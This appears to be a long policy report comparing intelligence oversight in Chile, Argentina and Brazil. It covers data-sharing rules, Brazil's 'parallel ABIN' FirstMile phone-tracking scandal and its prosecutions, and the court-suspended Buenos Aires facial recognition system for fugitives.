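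The services may also request information from private entities and from constitutionally autonomous bodies, such as the Electoral Service, which keeps the registers of party members. The article does not require any of them to comply.

For some data, the ANI does not depend on article 5 bis at all. Article 8 gives it access to three sets of records:

- the subscriber data that phone and internet companies hold on their customers;
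- the passenger information that the Interior Ministry manages;
- the tax system's information on who owns, controls and ultimately benefits from companies.

Another article names the tax service, customs, the prison service, the financial intelligence unit and the cybersecurity agency as "collaborating bodies". They must send data on activities that may affect national security, including personal data, directly to the service concerned.

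The 2004 law, published by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, directed the ANI to collect information "from all areas" and required state services to answer its requests. The original reform bill, Presidencia de la República's *Mensaje N° 192-366*, kept that duty without involving a judge. But it let only the ANI's director demand data from the wider administration, exempted constitutionally autonomous bodies, and covered companies only if the state had a majority stake.

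Congress then considered something much stricter. The Supreme Court described two later drafts in its 2025 opinion on the bill:

| Version | When a service needed a judge to obtain personal data |
|---|---|
| Original bill | Never |
| Draft of 2023 | Always, and also to pass the data outside the intelligence system |
| Draft of 2025 | Only for sensitive data, and only if the ANI was asking |
| Law of 2026 | Never, unless it uses one of the four special procedures |

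In 2023 the Corte Suprema welcomed the strict version, reasoning that applying the standard for intercepted communications to personal data gave the people affected consistent protection. In 2025, however, it did not know why the draft left out the military and police services, since no other measure that required a judge's approval made that distinction. But it also questioned the requirement itself.

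The court began with Chile's new data protection law, which takes effect in December 2026. Under that law, sensitive data includes any data that reveals a person's health, political or union affiliation, or socio-economic situation. The court noted that much of what the collaborating bodies hold would therefore be sensitive, and almost every exchange might have to go through a judge. The tax service would then receive court orders instead of acting as a collaborator. Article 24 of the data protection law lets state bodies exchange such data for national security without a judge, so the court suggested that Congress consider whether the intelligence law should be stricter.

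The practical half of this argument is good. A judge who had to approve every routine check on a company's owners would soon approve them without reading. The other half also supports the opposite conclusion, because if most of what the tax service knows about people is sensitive, there is reason to be careful about who receives it. Congress removed the requirement for a judge's approval entirely, though it could have kept it for health records, party membership or requests that cover thousands of people, and let officers look up company owners freely.

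Under the 2023 draft, a service also needed a judge's approval to pass personal data outside the intelligence system. The published law instead lets the head of the service authorise this whenever it is "indispensable" to the success of the system's work.

The remaining safeguards in Chile are mostly penalties for misuse. The services may not use intelligence for purposes outside the law, and officials who use secret information for their own or someone else's benefit face prison. The yearly number of special procedures reported to the Chamber's committee does not include requests for data.

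### Argentina's two communities

Argentina's SIDE used to request information from other state bodies case by case, often through the courts, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Decree 941/2025 replaced this with two permanent networks led by the SIDE.

The National Intelligence Community includes the intelligence agencies, the intelligence branches of the armed forces and federal police, and the Financial Information Unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The National Information Community covers much more of the civilian government. According to the Comisión Provincial por la Memoria, that community's members include the national identity registry, the migration directorate, customs, the arms registry, the space agency and the nuclear regulator. The SIDE can propose more members, and provinces can join by agreement. La Voz de San Justo reported that civilian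 members supply data but do no intelligence work. According to El Cronista, the government aimed to add economic, financial and health information to intelligence analysis.

A motion in the Cámara de Diputados against the decree objects that it lets the SIDE require information from the entire national public sector. Marval points out that data exchanges among the members remain subject to the intelligence law's prohibitions, so the Comisión's claim that they will exchange sensitive data "without any limit" is too strong. But the same decree weakened the most relevant prohibition, article 4's ban on targeting people for their opinions or memberships.

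Article 5 of the intelligence law may offer better protection. The version on vLex, which predates the decree, declares private records and records closed to the public inviolable throughout Argentina unless a court orders otherwise. Neither Marval nor the Comisión lists article 5 among the provisions the decree changed. The public cannot browse the identity registry or the migration directorate's files, so a judge could hold that the SIDE still needs a court order to search them.

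The SIDE would presumably reply that article 5 protects records against unauthorised reading, and that a registry that hands over its data has authorised it. This interpretation would let the decree's networks work as intended, but it would also let one part of the executive waive a protection that the law entrusts to the courts. Argentina's rule is therefore stronger than Chile's on paper, but the decree rests on the assumption that the rule does not apply.

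### Seeing one's own file

A person who could see what an agency held about them could at least correct mistakes and find out which office had passed the data on. Brazil's constitution lets people see and correct government records about themselves through a legal action called habeas data.

The parties in ADI 6529 asked the Supreme Court to guarantee that people the intelligence services had targeted could use it. They also wanted police and prosecutors to have access to intelligence files when investigating the services themselves. Cármen Lúcia declined to consider either request because the petition gave no specific arguments against the secrecy rules it challenged. The court therefore never decided whether those rules were constitutional. The best-known Brazilian ruling on intelligence data controls what goes into ABIN's files but gives nobody access to them.

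Chile's 2026 law exempts the intelligence system from the transparency law and from all of the data protection law except article 24, so people do not have the ordinary rights to see and correct the data the system holds on them.

If an intelligence agency told everyone who asked whether it held a file on them, a foreign spy could find out whether it had noticed him. Refusing to answer only people with files would reveal the same thing. An agency can avoid this by refusing everyone, but a law could also open files after a fixed number of years or let an outside official check a file on someone's behalf. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group, raised related questions in a brief to Ecuador's Constitutional Court about that country's intelligence law. The brief treated the duty to hand over data as a privacy problem separate from interception, and its arguments included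 data protection and access to public information.

### One traveller, three records

Officials often defend data sharing by arguing that the tax service, the border police and the hospital each collected their records lawfully, and that the intelligence service may lawfully receive each set. They argue that combining records the state already holds takes nothing more from the person, so the intelligence service should be free to do it.

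Suppose a teacher in Santiago sold a flat last year and has flown to Buenos Aires for two nights every month since. An officer who sees only the sale in her tax records and the flights in her passenger data might suspect that she is carrying cash for somebody. He then asks the public hospital for her records and learns that she has cancer and that her doctor referred her to a specialist in Buenos Aires.

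In this case, combining the records cleared her. If the officer had stopped after two, he might have applied to tap her phone, and a justice might have agreed. Data sharing sometimes spares innocent people more intrusive surveillance, and a complete ban on combining records would also stop an agency from comparing customs declarations with tax returns to find a smuggler's shell company.

But the officer now knows about an illness that she may have told nobody about at work. The hospital did not know about the flat, the tax service did not know about the cancer, and the border police knew only that she travelled. By combining their records, the state learned something that none of its offices had known, so it did take something more from her.

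The argument is also wrong about what made each record lawful. The hospital could ask about her health because it was treating her, and that reason does not cover a financial investigation. If lawful collection justified every later use, the state could get around the limits on what intelligence services may collect by having another office collect the data first.

The strongest objection to letting agencies obtain personal data without a judge comes from Chile's own warrant rules. To learn of a teacher's illness by reading her messages, an intelligence officer would have to convince a Supreme Court justice that the information was indispensable, and the permission would expire after 90 days. He could get the same information from her hospital with a request from the head of his service, and article 5 bis sets no time limit on keeping the answer.

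Brazil's rule would protect her better, though not completely. Each transfer to ABIN would need its own reason. Unexplained money is a reason to look at tax records, though a poor one for opening a medical file, and the officer would at least have to write down why he wanted it. But the conditions in ADI 6529 apply when data moves to ABIN. They do not clearly require a new reason when an officer searches records ABIN already holds, so the agency needs to make fewer requests as it stores more data.

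The teacher's case also assumes that the officer started with her. He could instead search the databases for everyone who had sold property and then travelled often. That would give him a list of strangers, most of them with ordinary explanations, and he would have to open more of their records to find out which ones had such explanations. In Chile he could do this without naming any of them to anyone outside the government.

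## Investigation and punishment after the fact

Software can record what an officer types when he searches databases for strangers, even if he never has to name a suspect to anyone. Such records are central to Brazil's "parallel ABIN" case, the best documented abuse of an intelligence agency in the three countries since military rule. Prosecutors say that between mid-2019 and 2022 a group inside ABIN used the agency's staff and tools against opponents of President Jair Bolsonaro. No judge or committee stopped it at the time, and investigators had to reconstruct it afterwards.

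### A tool that bypassed the phone companies

A mobile network must track roughly where every phone is to connect calls. FirstMile, a program sold by the Israeli company Cognyte, took that information from Brazil's networks without the phone companies needing to know. According to A Gazeta do Amapá, it could follow up to 10,000 phones in twelve months, build a history of each phone's movements and send real-time alerts when one moved.

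FirstMile therefore bypassed both the judge and the phone company involved in an ordinary wiretap. Brasil de Fato reported that the Federal Police concluded the agency had repeatedly broken into the telephone network, which it had no authority to do.

A list of the places somebody visits can reveal an illness, a love affair or a journalist's source as surely as a phone call can, and the *Escher* judgment already protected call records. Both points weaken an argument that ABIN's defenders could make, that the program intercepted nothing because it collected locations and never conversations.

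ABIN bought FirstMile without a tender for 5.7 million reais in December 2018, in the last weeks of Michel Temer's government, and Bolsonaro's government inherited it. Alexandre Ramagem, the federal police officer whom prosecutors describe as the group's commander, took over the agency only in July 2019, though some press accounts place the purchase under him. Tracking began in February 2019, before he arrived, so the group cannot be responsible for all of it.

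### What the query records showed

FirstMile logged 60,734 location queries between 2019 and 2021, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). Correio Braziliense's *PF coloca Bolsonaro no centro da Abin paralela* (2025), an account of the police's final report, puts the number of phones tracked from February 2019 to April 2021 at 1,800. That works out at about 34 queries per phone. Police had earlier counted at least 33,000 illegal trackings, according to Brazil Reports' *Police identify 33,000 illegal cell phone monitoring during Bolsonaro government* (2023). The press accounts do not explain how that count relates to the 60,734 queries.

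The timing of the queries is as revealing as their number. Congresso em Foco reported that about 30,000 were made during the 2020 municipal election period, a pattern nobody could have seen from any single query.

The police found politicians, journalists, lawyers, civil servants and Supreme Court justices among the people tracked. They included Rodrigo Maia, a former speaker of the Chamber of Deputies, and Simone Sibilio, the prosecutor who coordinated the task force on the murders of Rio de Janeiro councillor Marielle Franco and her driver. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who supervised the inquiry, also cited the case of Hugo Loss, an environmental official who lost his post in 2020 after coordinating raids on illegal mining in the Amazon state of Pará.

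A query log shows which phone an officer looked up and when, but not why. An officer could claim he checked a justice's location because somebody had threatened the justice. The police therefore needed other evidence of purpose, and some of it came from the comptroller general's office, the federal government's internal auditor. The auditors found that Ramagem had printed a list of the Federal Police's electoral inquiries in Rio de Janeiro state, with each suspect's name, political office and party. They also found a summary about Sibilio without the agency's letterhead, in the same style as the unsigned reports the group allegedly wrote to spread false stories.

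Phone tracking was one part of the scheme. According to the police, a political group around Bolsonaro and his son Carlos, a Rio councillor, chose the targets, Ramagem's group inside ABIN collected information on them, and a third group turned it into disinformation. ABIN drones filmed a 2021 rally for printed ballots, a cause Bolsonaro used to cast doubt on electronic voting. The police also believe that ABIN compiled dossiers to interfere in investigations of two of the president's other sons.

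In one of those cases, two of Ramagem's subordinates, Giancarlo Gomes Rodrigues and Marcelo Bormevet, tried to follow Allan Lucena to shift suspicion away from Jair Renan Bolsonaro. They tried to use FirstMile and failed. Rodrigues complained that the agency's tracking system was sorely missed, according to Congresso em Foco. His complaint is a small piece of evidence that losing the tool hindered the group, although the loss did not end the attempt.

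### What the agency's own controls did

ABIN stopped using FirstMile in May 2021 after an internal inquiry, but the public learned of the program only in March 2023. The agency opened a formal investigation on 21 March 2023, a week after the press report. According to ABIN, quoted in Brasil de Fato, its inspectorate had just finished a special inspection of how staff had used the tool. The inspectors had probably started before the story broke, which counts in their favour, but the formal investigation still came almost two years after the agency stopped using the tool.

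In October 2023 the police arrested two employees who knew about the misuse and had allegedly threatened to reveal it to avoid dismissal in a disciplinary case. Internal controls depend on staff reporting abuse, but here the secrecy that hid the abuse also made knowledge of it useful as leverage.

The police also alleged that officials had bought the tool irregularly and had tried to conceal the scheme and obstruct the inquiry. Officers who went to search ABIN's headquarters in January 2024 met resistance. Moraes had to issue a second order threatening to arrest anyone who interfered, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). By then Bolsonaro had been out of office for more than a year. In April 2025 the police questioned Luiz Fernando Corrêa, who headed the agency under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on suspicion of obstruction.

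Congress contributed little. The CCAI was not meeting in the first half of 2024. On 31 January, the president of Congress asked Justice Moraes for case information that Congress's own committee had the right to inspect (Congresso Nacional, *Ofício nº 01/2024-PRESID/CN/ADVOSF*, 2024). A deputy seeking a full congressional inquiry had 16 of the 171 signatures needed when the January searches took place.

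### From a newspaper report to 36 accused

On 14 March 2023 the newspaper *O Globo* reported that ABIN had confirmed using a secret program to monitor targets under Bolsonaro. The next day Flávio Dino, Lula's justice minister, ordered the Federal Police to investigate. According to *Brasil de Fato*, Dino argued that ABIN had no authority to investigate individuals, since that was the job of the police, supervised by prosecutors.

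The police acted publicly in October 2023, executing 25 search warrants and making the two arrests. On 25 January 2024 they carried out 21 more searches, and Moraes suspended seven federal police officers. Four days later the police searched Carlos Bolsonaro's home.

Moraes published the final police report, which formally accused 36 people, on 18 June 2025. In Brazil this step, called *indiciamento*, records the police's view that the evidence points to a person, and a prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges. The alleged crimes included criminal organisation, illegal interception, breaking into devices, misuse of restricted access, corruption and obstruction. The police put Bolsonaro at the head of the scheme but left him off the list because he was already on trial for criminal organisation in the case over his attempt to stay in power after losing the 2022 election.

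*Petição n. 11.108* (Gonet Branco, 2026), a filing by Brazil's chief prosecutor, Paulo Gonet, explains that much of the material from the spying inquiry had already served as the basis for two coup cases. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Ramagem, Rodrigues and Bormevet in those cases. Bolsonaro received a sentence of 27 years and three months, which took into account the illegal monitoring of public authorities, according to Crítica's *Moraes arquiva investigação contra Bolsonaro no caso Abin Paralela* (2026).

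In December 2025 the court convicted five more defendants, two of whom had misused information about people. Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* reports that prosecutors accused Marcelo Câmara, a Bolsonaro adviser, of secretly following Moraes's movements in December 2022. Marília de Alencar, the Justice Ministry's former intelligence director, allegedly compiled the data behind the police roadblocks that hindered Lula's voters in the 2022 run-off.

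### How the rest of the case left the Supreme Court

Moraes asked Gonet in June 2025 to decide whether to charge the accused. Brasil 247's *Inquérito da Abin Paralela completa um ano sem decisão da PGR* (2026) reported on 17 June that he still had not decided. Gonet filed his answer the next day without charging anyone.

Gonet asked the Supreme Court to send what remained of the case to a lower court. The constitution lets the Supreme Court try only certain office-holders, such as presidents and members of Congress, for ordinary crimes. He wrote that Bolsonaro was the only suspect with that status, and that the court had already judged his conduct in full. It had also used all the evidence about Ramagem, Rodrigues and Bormevet, who had taken part directly in his plan. The other suspects had mostly breached their duties as officials. Even if their acts had remotely helped Bolsonaro, Gonet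 thought the link was too weak to keep them before the Supreme Court.

On 20 July 2026 Moraes divided the case as follows, according to ISTOÉ's *Abin paralela* (2026):

| Suspects | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro, Ramagem, Bormevet, Rodrigues | Closed | The court had already judged the same facts |
| Corrêa and four other officials from ABIN's later leadership | Closed | The police had not specified what each person did |
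| 28 others, including Carlos Bolsonaro | Sent to the federal courts in Brasília | No right to trial in the Supreme Court |

The three groups add up to the 36 without Bolsonaro, whom the police had not formally accused. Moraes also ordered that the evidence remain available for other cases.

The decision on the second group went further than Gonet's June request, which had not asked the court to clear anybody. Moraes held that the police had offered only "generic conclusions" about obstruction. This was a reasonable objection, since a suspect cannot defend himself against an accusation that does not say what he did. But one of the five, José Fernando Moraes Chuy, had been ABIN's inspector, and there will now probably never be a trial over whether the people in charge of its internal controls helped to hide the scheme.

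The coup cases also left open whether an officer commits a crime simply by tracking a phone through FirstMile. The charges against the four men included coup d'état, the violent abolition of democratic rule, armed criminal organisation and damage to public property, but not illegal interception or breaking into devices. The question is now for the court handling the 28 remaining suspects to decide, if prosecutors charge them.

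### Argentina's dismissals

Argentina's espionage cases concern the AFI under President Mauricio Macri, mainly between 2016 and 2019. They too came to light after a change of government. Alberto Fernández took office in December 2019 and appointed an outside administrator, who went through the agency's files and filed criminal complaints. In its "mafia state" report, the Bicameral Commission's Peronist majority treated the spying as government policy, not the work of a few bad agents.

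The judges who made the final rulings disagreed. In one case, AFI agents had written reports on relatives of the 44 crew members of the *ARA San Juan*, a navy submarine lost in November 2017, while the families campaigned for a search. A federal judge charged Macri in December 2021, but an appeals chamber in Buenos Aires dismissed the case against him in July 2022, reasoning that the agents had been gathering information for the president's security. Another case concerned a group of agents who called their phone chat "Super Mario Bros" and watched politicians from several parties. The appeals judges found no plan directed from above and treated the agents as acting on their own.

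Hardly anyone disputed that agents had written reports on the families. The argument was about why, and the word "merely" in article 4 left room for a second reason. Presidential security is a convenient one, because almost any group that wants to confront a president in public can be said to affect the president's security.

Macri's allies called the prosecutions persecution, and his opponents accused the appeals judges of protecting him. Because the Commission's majority was made up of Macri's rivals, its findings were easy to dismiss as campaigning, even where the documents were genuine. In Brazil, the claim that the spying served a political purpose rested partly on the timing of thousands of queries around elections, which could be established without interpreting an agent's writing.

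### What exposure depended on

The case depended first on stored records. Without FirstMile's log, it would have consisted mostly of messages and unsigned documents whose meaning the defence could contest. Peru offers an older example of officials incriminated by their own records. *Gobierno de la inteligencia en la Argentina y el Perú* (Estévez, 2020) recounts how videos of the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos in corrupt dealings with politicians, judges and media owners became public in 2000 and helped bring down Alberto Fujimori's government.

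Investigations depend on records surviving, but the people those records incriminate often hold them. According to A Gazeta do Acre's (2024) summary of the police account, the ABIN group included one man who handled the query logs. As worded, the ADI 6529 ruling requires access logs for data that other public bodies supply to ABIN. A tool the agency buys and runs itself seems to fall outside that requirement.

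The change of government also mattered. ABIN gave up the tool in May 2021, but the police did not open an inquiry until a minister from the opposing side ordered one in March 2023. A new government has much more reason to expose its predecessor than to embarrass the agency it now runs, which may help explain why the searches met resistance under Lula.

The investigators came from the federal police, a force outside the agency, and had a judge willing to threaten arrests. They were not fully independent, since Ramagem and the seven people Moraes suspended were also federal police officers. The comptroller's office worked separately and found some of the most revealing documents, but its inquiry into FirstMile was still open in June 2024 (Corregedoria-Geral da União, 2024).

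None of this began until the press published the story, because the victims could not have started it. In 2024 a person who asked whether ABIN had targeted somebody was told that even a "yes" or "no" would expose how the agency works, according to a decision published on gov.br (2024). Prerrogativas, a group of lawyers who suspected that some of their members were targets, had to petition the Supreme Court for the names. Civil society organisations, some of them victims, learned what ABIN had done from the partial release of the court file, and in July 2024 they asked the Justice Ministry for protection in a statement published by Sou da Paz.

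These conditions rarely come together. At least ten Brazilian states had contracts with the company that supplied FirstMile, Brasil de Fato reported, and Goiás's contract provided for 10,000 accesses. State police may have had lawful reasons and court orders for their searches, but the contracts don't show whether they did, and a change of president does not make a state's files available. In ADPF 1143, a spyware case pending before the Supreme Court, the petitioner is asking for rules that would cover such tools nationwide.

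### Late punishment, for a different crime

Critics of relying on prosecution can point to its delays. The last known FirstMile tracking took place in April 2021, and more than five years later 28 of the 36 accused still did not know whether they would be charged. A conviction in 2028 would not restore Loss to the post he had long since lost or change the 2020 elections.

Another problem is that the four men the courts punished had taken part in an attempted coup, and the spying was one stage of it. These judgments would do little to deter an intelligence chief who tracks his president's opponents, helps the president's sons and then leaves office peacefully, and Argentina's outcome would reassure him further.

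Defenders of the prosecutions reply that the convictions deter abuse. A court sentenced a former president to 27 years and convicted the head of the intelligence service he had used, which had never happened before in Brazil. ABIN officers now know that their queries can turn up in a criminal file and that a sympathetic president may lose the next election. That could make some of them refuse an order, or at least ask for it in writing.

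The police found some of the evidence for the coup cases because they were investigating illegal spying. If they had left the spying to ABIN's own inspectors as a lesser abuse, the coup prosecutions would have been weaker.

The deterrence argument holds for presidents and their closest aides but applies less to the middle ranks. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and here detection depended on a newspaper, an election and a log. What happens to the 28 is therefore a better test of deterrence than Bolsonaro's sentence. People like them do most of the ordinary work of surveillance and never plan a coup. If their cases lapse, officers will conclude that illegal surveillance is safe as long as they stay out of coup plots.

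### The Supreme Court as victim, investigator and judge

The group had also targeted the court that imposed these penalties, and justices' phones were among those it tracked. Câmara followed Moraes, and another defendant drew up a plan to kill him. Moraes nevertheless authorised the searches, published the police report and decided who would face further proceedings.

Moraes received the spying case because it was connected to Inquiry 4781, which the court opened in 2019 without a prosecutor's request to investigate false stories and threats against its members. Gazeta do Povo, a newspaper critical of Moraes, keeps a list of his decisions that it considers abusive, including several from this inquiry. In May 2023, for instance, he gave Google, Meta and others one hour to remove ads and texts that called an internet regulation bill the "Censorship Bill". In the coup trial, Justice Luiz Fux,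 the only dissenter, voted to annul the case against Bolsonaro on the grounds that the defendants no longer held the offices that would give the court jurisdiction.

The court's supporters argue that nobody else would have acted. The executive ran the agency, Congress's committee was idle, and the prosecutor's office under Bolsonaro showed little interest in investigating him. They can add that disqualifying every judge whom an agency has spied on would let the agency remove judges it feared by spying on them. That is a good reason for the court to keep such a case, but a weaker one for leaving it with the justice whom the suspects had singled out, when ten others were available.

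The Federal Police, which had uncovered the parallel ABIN, had itself been writing intelligence reports on how Justice André Mendonça was supervising two sensitive investigations, into the collapse of Banco Master and into fraud at the social security agency. Moraes made the reports public on 3 September 2026 through Inquiry 4781. In *Petição 16.662*, Mendonça (2026) concluded that the force's director, Andrei Rodrigues, and its intelligence chief had to be suspended.

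The order describes at least six reports from August 2026, unsigned and without letterhead. In one, the writer speculated that the solicitor general had declined to appeal against Mendonça's decisions in order to protect a political relationship with him, and listed their shared religious background as context. The writer built this theory from seven linked propositions and rated confidence in the whole chain as low. The writer accepted that the theory could not support any formal step, but concluded that it was enough to authorise "monitoring and directed collection".

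Mendonça treated that phrase as proof that the police had been monitoring him. It is somewhat weaker evidence than that, because a document can authorise surveillance that nobody carries out, and much of what he quotes is commentary on his rulings. The reasoning is still alarming, because a guess too weak to put in a letter was considered sufficient grounds to start gathering information on a judge.

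He relied on the two rulings that had restricted intelligence reports since 2020, ADPF 722 on the anti-fascist dossier and ADI 6529 on data sharing. Mendonça had been justice minister when his ministry compiled the dossier. Moraes had voted against the dossier and had said that intelligence reports may guide security work but may not be used to punish anyone. Six years later, Moraes placed such reports in a criminal inquiry. Their release also revealed sealed police requests concerning two politicians, which Mendonça said had ruined any chance of surprise.

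Mendonça also had a conflict of interest, since he was ordering the suspension of officials for what they had written about him. The chief prosecutor's office sided with him on the main points. Maia and Mendes (2026) reported in *PGR não vê crime de abuso de autoridade de Mendonça em investigação* that in October the office saw no crime of abuse of authority in how he had run the investigations, and took the view that the reports Moraes had presented could not serve as evidence.

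## Facial recognition and other AI systems already in use

FirstMile tracked only the phone numbers that ABIN's officers entered, whereas facial recognition software measures every face that passes a camera and compares it with a list. Most of the AI surveillance publicly known in Argentina, Brazil and Chile belongs to police forces and city governments, not intelligence agencies. The best documented system is in Buenos Aires, where a court had experts examine the database.

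### How Buenos Aires searched for fugitives

The city's security ministry approved the Fugitive Facial Recognition System by resolution on 24 April 2019 and switched it on the next day. A company called Danaide installed it, reportedly with software from NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*. The fullest account of how it worked is Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022), a judgment by the city judge Elena Liberatori. It describes four steps:

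1. Every morning at seven, the system downloaded CoNaRC, the national database of people whom courts want found. CoNaRC holds names, identity numbers and case details, but no photographs.
2. The system sent each new identity number to Renaper, the national identity registry, which returned the photograph of the person with that number.
3. The software compared these photographs with the faces passing up to 300 cameras at a time, out of the ministry's 9,500.
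4. When it found a likely match, it alerted police at a monitoring centre. They radioed an officer in the street, who stopped the person, checked their identity and asked the court that had issued the order what to do.

Officials stressed that police never detained anyone unless a court told them to, but police stopped people before the court answered.

### Wrongful stops

The second step caused much of the trouble. If a court's order carried the wrong identity number, the registry returned a stranger's photograph and the system searched for that person. Better face-matching software would not have corrected the error and would have found the wrong person sooner.

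On 25 June 2019 police stopped a man at Callao metro station in Buenos Aires over a 2002 armed robbery case that had nothing to do with him. They kept him on the platform for an hour, then took him to a police station, where they fingerprinted and photographed him. They released him after more than three hours. Officials had received letters asking them to correct the entry, but it was still in the database in September. In July eight officers ran after a woman at Retiro station because of an order that a court had reportedly cancelled. Another man was detained twice. The city's ombudsman collected these cases, and Biometric Update cites *Wired*'s count of 140 database errors that led to police checks or arrests.

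The city told the court that the system had produced no false positives since September 2019, and that any wrongful detentions came from errors in CoNaRC. This may be true if a "false positive" means only that the software confused two faces. Liberatori rejected this defense, holding that the city could not run a system on a database with known faults and then blame the database. CoNaRC's managers had warned that using it this way could lead to wrongful detentions. In October 2020 they cleaned it up, reducing it from 46,000 records to 33,000.

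### Why most alerts can be false

Even with a perfect list, a camera that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts, because almost nobody who walks past is wanted. Suppose the cameras scan a million faces in a day and 50 of them belong to wanted people. The software recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

- true alerts: 50 × 0.9 = 45
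- false alerts: 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are right: 45 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 4.3 per cent, or about one in 23

This system raises no alert for 99.9 per cent of the innocent people it scans, but an officer who acted on every alert would stop 22 innocent people for each fugitive.

Current systems do better in tests, though their accuracy depends heavily on the length of the list. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At one setting it recognised 89 per cent of the people on the list. It wrongly matched 0.002 per cent of passers-by against a list of 1,000 people and 0.017 per cent against a list of 10,000. In the million-face example, that would mean 20 false alerts with the shorter list and 170 with the longer one, so the share of alerts that were right would fall from about two in three to about one in five.

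Buenos Aires searched for roughly 40,000 people. If errors kept growing in proportion to the list, the same software at the same setting would produce about 700 false alerts a day, and one alert in 17 would be right. Police can avoid this by requiring a closer match, but they would then miss more fugitives. London's Metropolitan Police reported only ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, so the one-in-23 figure does not hold for every use of facial recognition.

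According to the city's own figures, the system had produced 3,059 alerts by 15 August 2019, and police had brought 1,648 people before the courts by 30 October. The plaintiffs divided the second number by the first and called the system 54 per cent effective. But the two counts end on different dates, and if the alerts continued after August, the true share was lower. Calculating the false match rate would also require knowing how many faces the cameras scanned.

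### Photographs of people nobody was looking for

City law allowed the system to search only for people wanted by a court. Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), a resolution by federal prosecutors, notes that adding anyone else without a court order was forbidden. Officials assured the first judge in the case that the link to the registry was automatic and left them no discretion.

But the registry's records showed that the city's security ministry asked it for personal data and photographs about 9.9 million times between April 2019 and March 2022. The requests up to December 2021 covered about seven million different people, while CoNaRC never held more than about 46,000 records.

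The 9.9 million requests show that the city could look up almost anyone and that nobody could later establish why, but they do not prove that the cameras were used to search for millions of people. The ministry had a single connection to the registry, which did not know the purpose of each request. More than half a million requests date from the summer of 2021–22, when the system was supposedly off, so the ministry must also have been using the connection for something else. The search engine held 40,689 people.

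The evidence on the search engine is more damaging. The experts compared two of the city's files with the national list, CoNaRC, and found 7,414 identity numbers in one and 8,045 in the other that were not on it. Liberatori added these and concluded that the city had loaded 15,459 people without legal grounds. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) repeats the total. But the first file was used to fill the search engine and the second listed the people in it, so many of the same people probably appear in both. The real number may be nearer 8,000, which would still be a fifth of everyone the system was searching for.

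The system also lacked the records needed to hold anyone responsible. Seventeen accounts, with user names including "Admin" and "Testing", had full administrator rights, and the judge found that none could be tied to a real person. Somebody had permanently deleted 356 people's records by hand, so nobody can find out who those people were or why the city had been seeking them. The logs recorded occasional use until 12 December 2020, although officials had told the court that they switched the system off that April because of the pandemic.

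### The rulings and the conditions for restarting

In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system. According to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*, his decision followed the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list. La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported that in July the city's highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order. Liberatori took over the case and ruled against the city on 7 September.

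She objected that the city had introduced facial recognition before the legal safeguards existed, but she did not hold that the technology is unconstitutional in itself. The city legislature had not formed the special committee that was supposed to monitor video surveillance, and the ombudsman lacked the information needed for an audit. The ministry had done no internal audit and could not show that it had studied the effects on personal data. It cited an agreement with the University of La Plata for an outside audit, but it had signed the agreement two years after the launch and did not produce the final report.

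Her order lets the city restart the system once the legislative committee and the ombudsman are working properly. In her reasoning, she also calls for a register of the surveillance data, a prior study of the system's effect on personal data, and a public debate. In April 2023 an appeals court upheld her decision and ruled that the city could not restart the system until it met a series of requirements, according to CELS (2023), one of the plaintiffs.

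Inspecting the software has been the hardest requirement to meet. Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, identifies two "blind spots" in the appeal ruling: how the city bought the software and the trade secrets surrounding it. An auditor who cannot see how a private company's program works can test its results but not fully explain its errors. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* explains that a court kept the system off in February 2024 because the parties still had not agreed on how to audit it.

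The system was still suspended when Amnesty International published its report in August 2026. By then the city had written a new procedure for loading the list, Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Gestión de la Herramienta del Sistema de Identificación de Prófugos (SIP)* (2023). It requires staff to check each entry against the identity registry before loading it and to report mismatches. This is an improvement, but staff compare only the identity number and the person's sex. If a court enters one man's number in another man's case, the two records agree and the wrong face goes into the search engine. The procedure also gives no role to the ombudsman or the legislature.

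The city has also kept buying equipment. In 2024 and 2025 it ordered about 3,400 cameras for 850 camera points, and in November 2025 it bought a licence for Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with more than 70 billion images collected from the internet. In March 2026 the city told Amnesty International that neither it nor its police were using Clearview, because of the court orders. The case is therefore a rare example of a control that has stopped an AI surveillance system for years. But the control applies only to the city, and *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reported that several provinces were adopting similar systems.

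### Argentina's AI security unit

One politician who shared the 2022 ruling against the city on social media was Javier Milei, then an opposition deputy. In July 2024, seven months into his presidency, his Security Ministry created the Artificial Intelligence Unit Applied to Security through Resolution 710/2024. The unit sits under the ministry's cybercrime directorate and brings in representatives of the federal police and security forces. It may:

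- patrol open social networks, apps and websites;
- analyse camera images in real time and use facial recognition;
- monitor areas with drones;
- apply machine learning to past crime data to predict future crimes.

The resolution does not provide for outside control or an assessment of the effect on rights. It is unclear how much of its assigned work the unit does. In June 2025 the ministry told Amnesty International that the unit's internal rules were still being prepared. In February 2026 it replied that four of the five federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit. The fifth, the Federal Police, has its own facial recognition system.

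The ministry says that specialists use this system only on evidence from criminal investigations, with a judge's authorisation, and that its result is only one element in an expert's opinion. Such use would be much narrower than scanning faces in the street. But in a Federal Police video filmed at a demonstration and published in February 2026, an officer said that drone footage could be processed later with facial recognition to identify people. Five months earlier, Patricia Bullrich, then security minister, had said that the drones had nothing to do with demonstrations. The video shows that police consider protest footage suitable for facial recognition, though it does not prove that they identified any protester.

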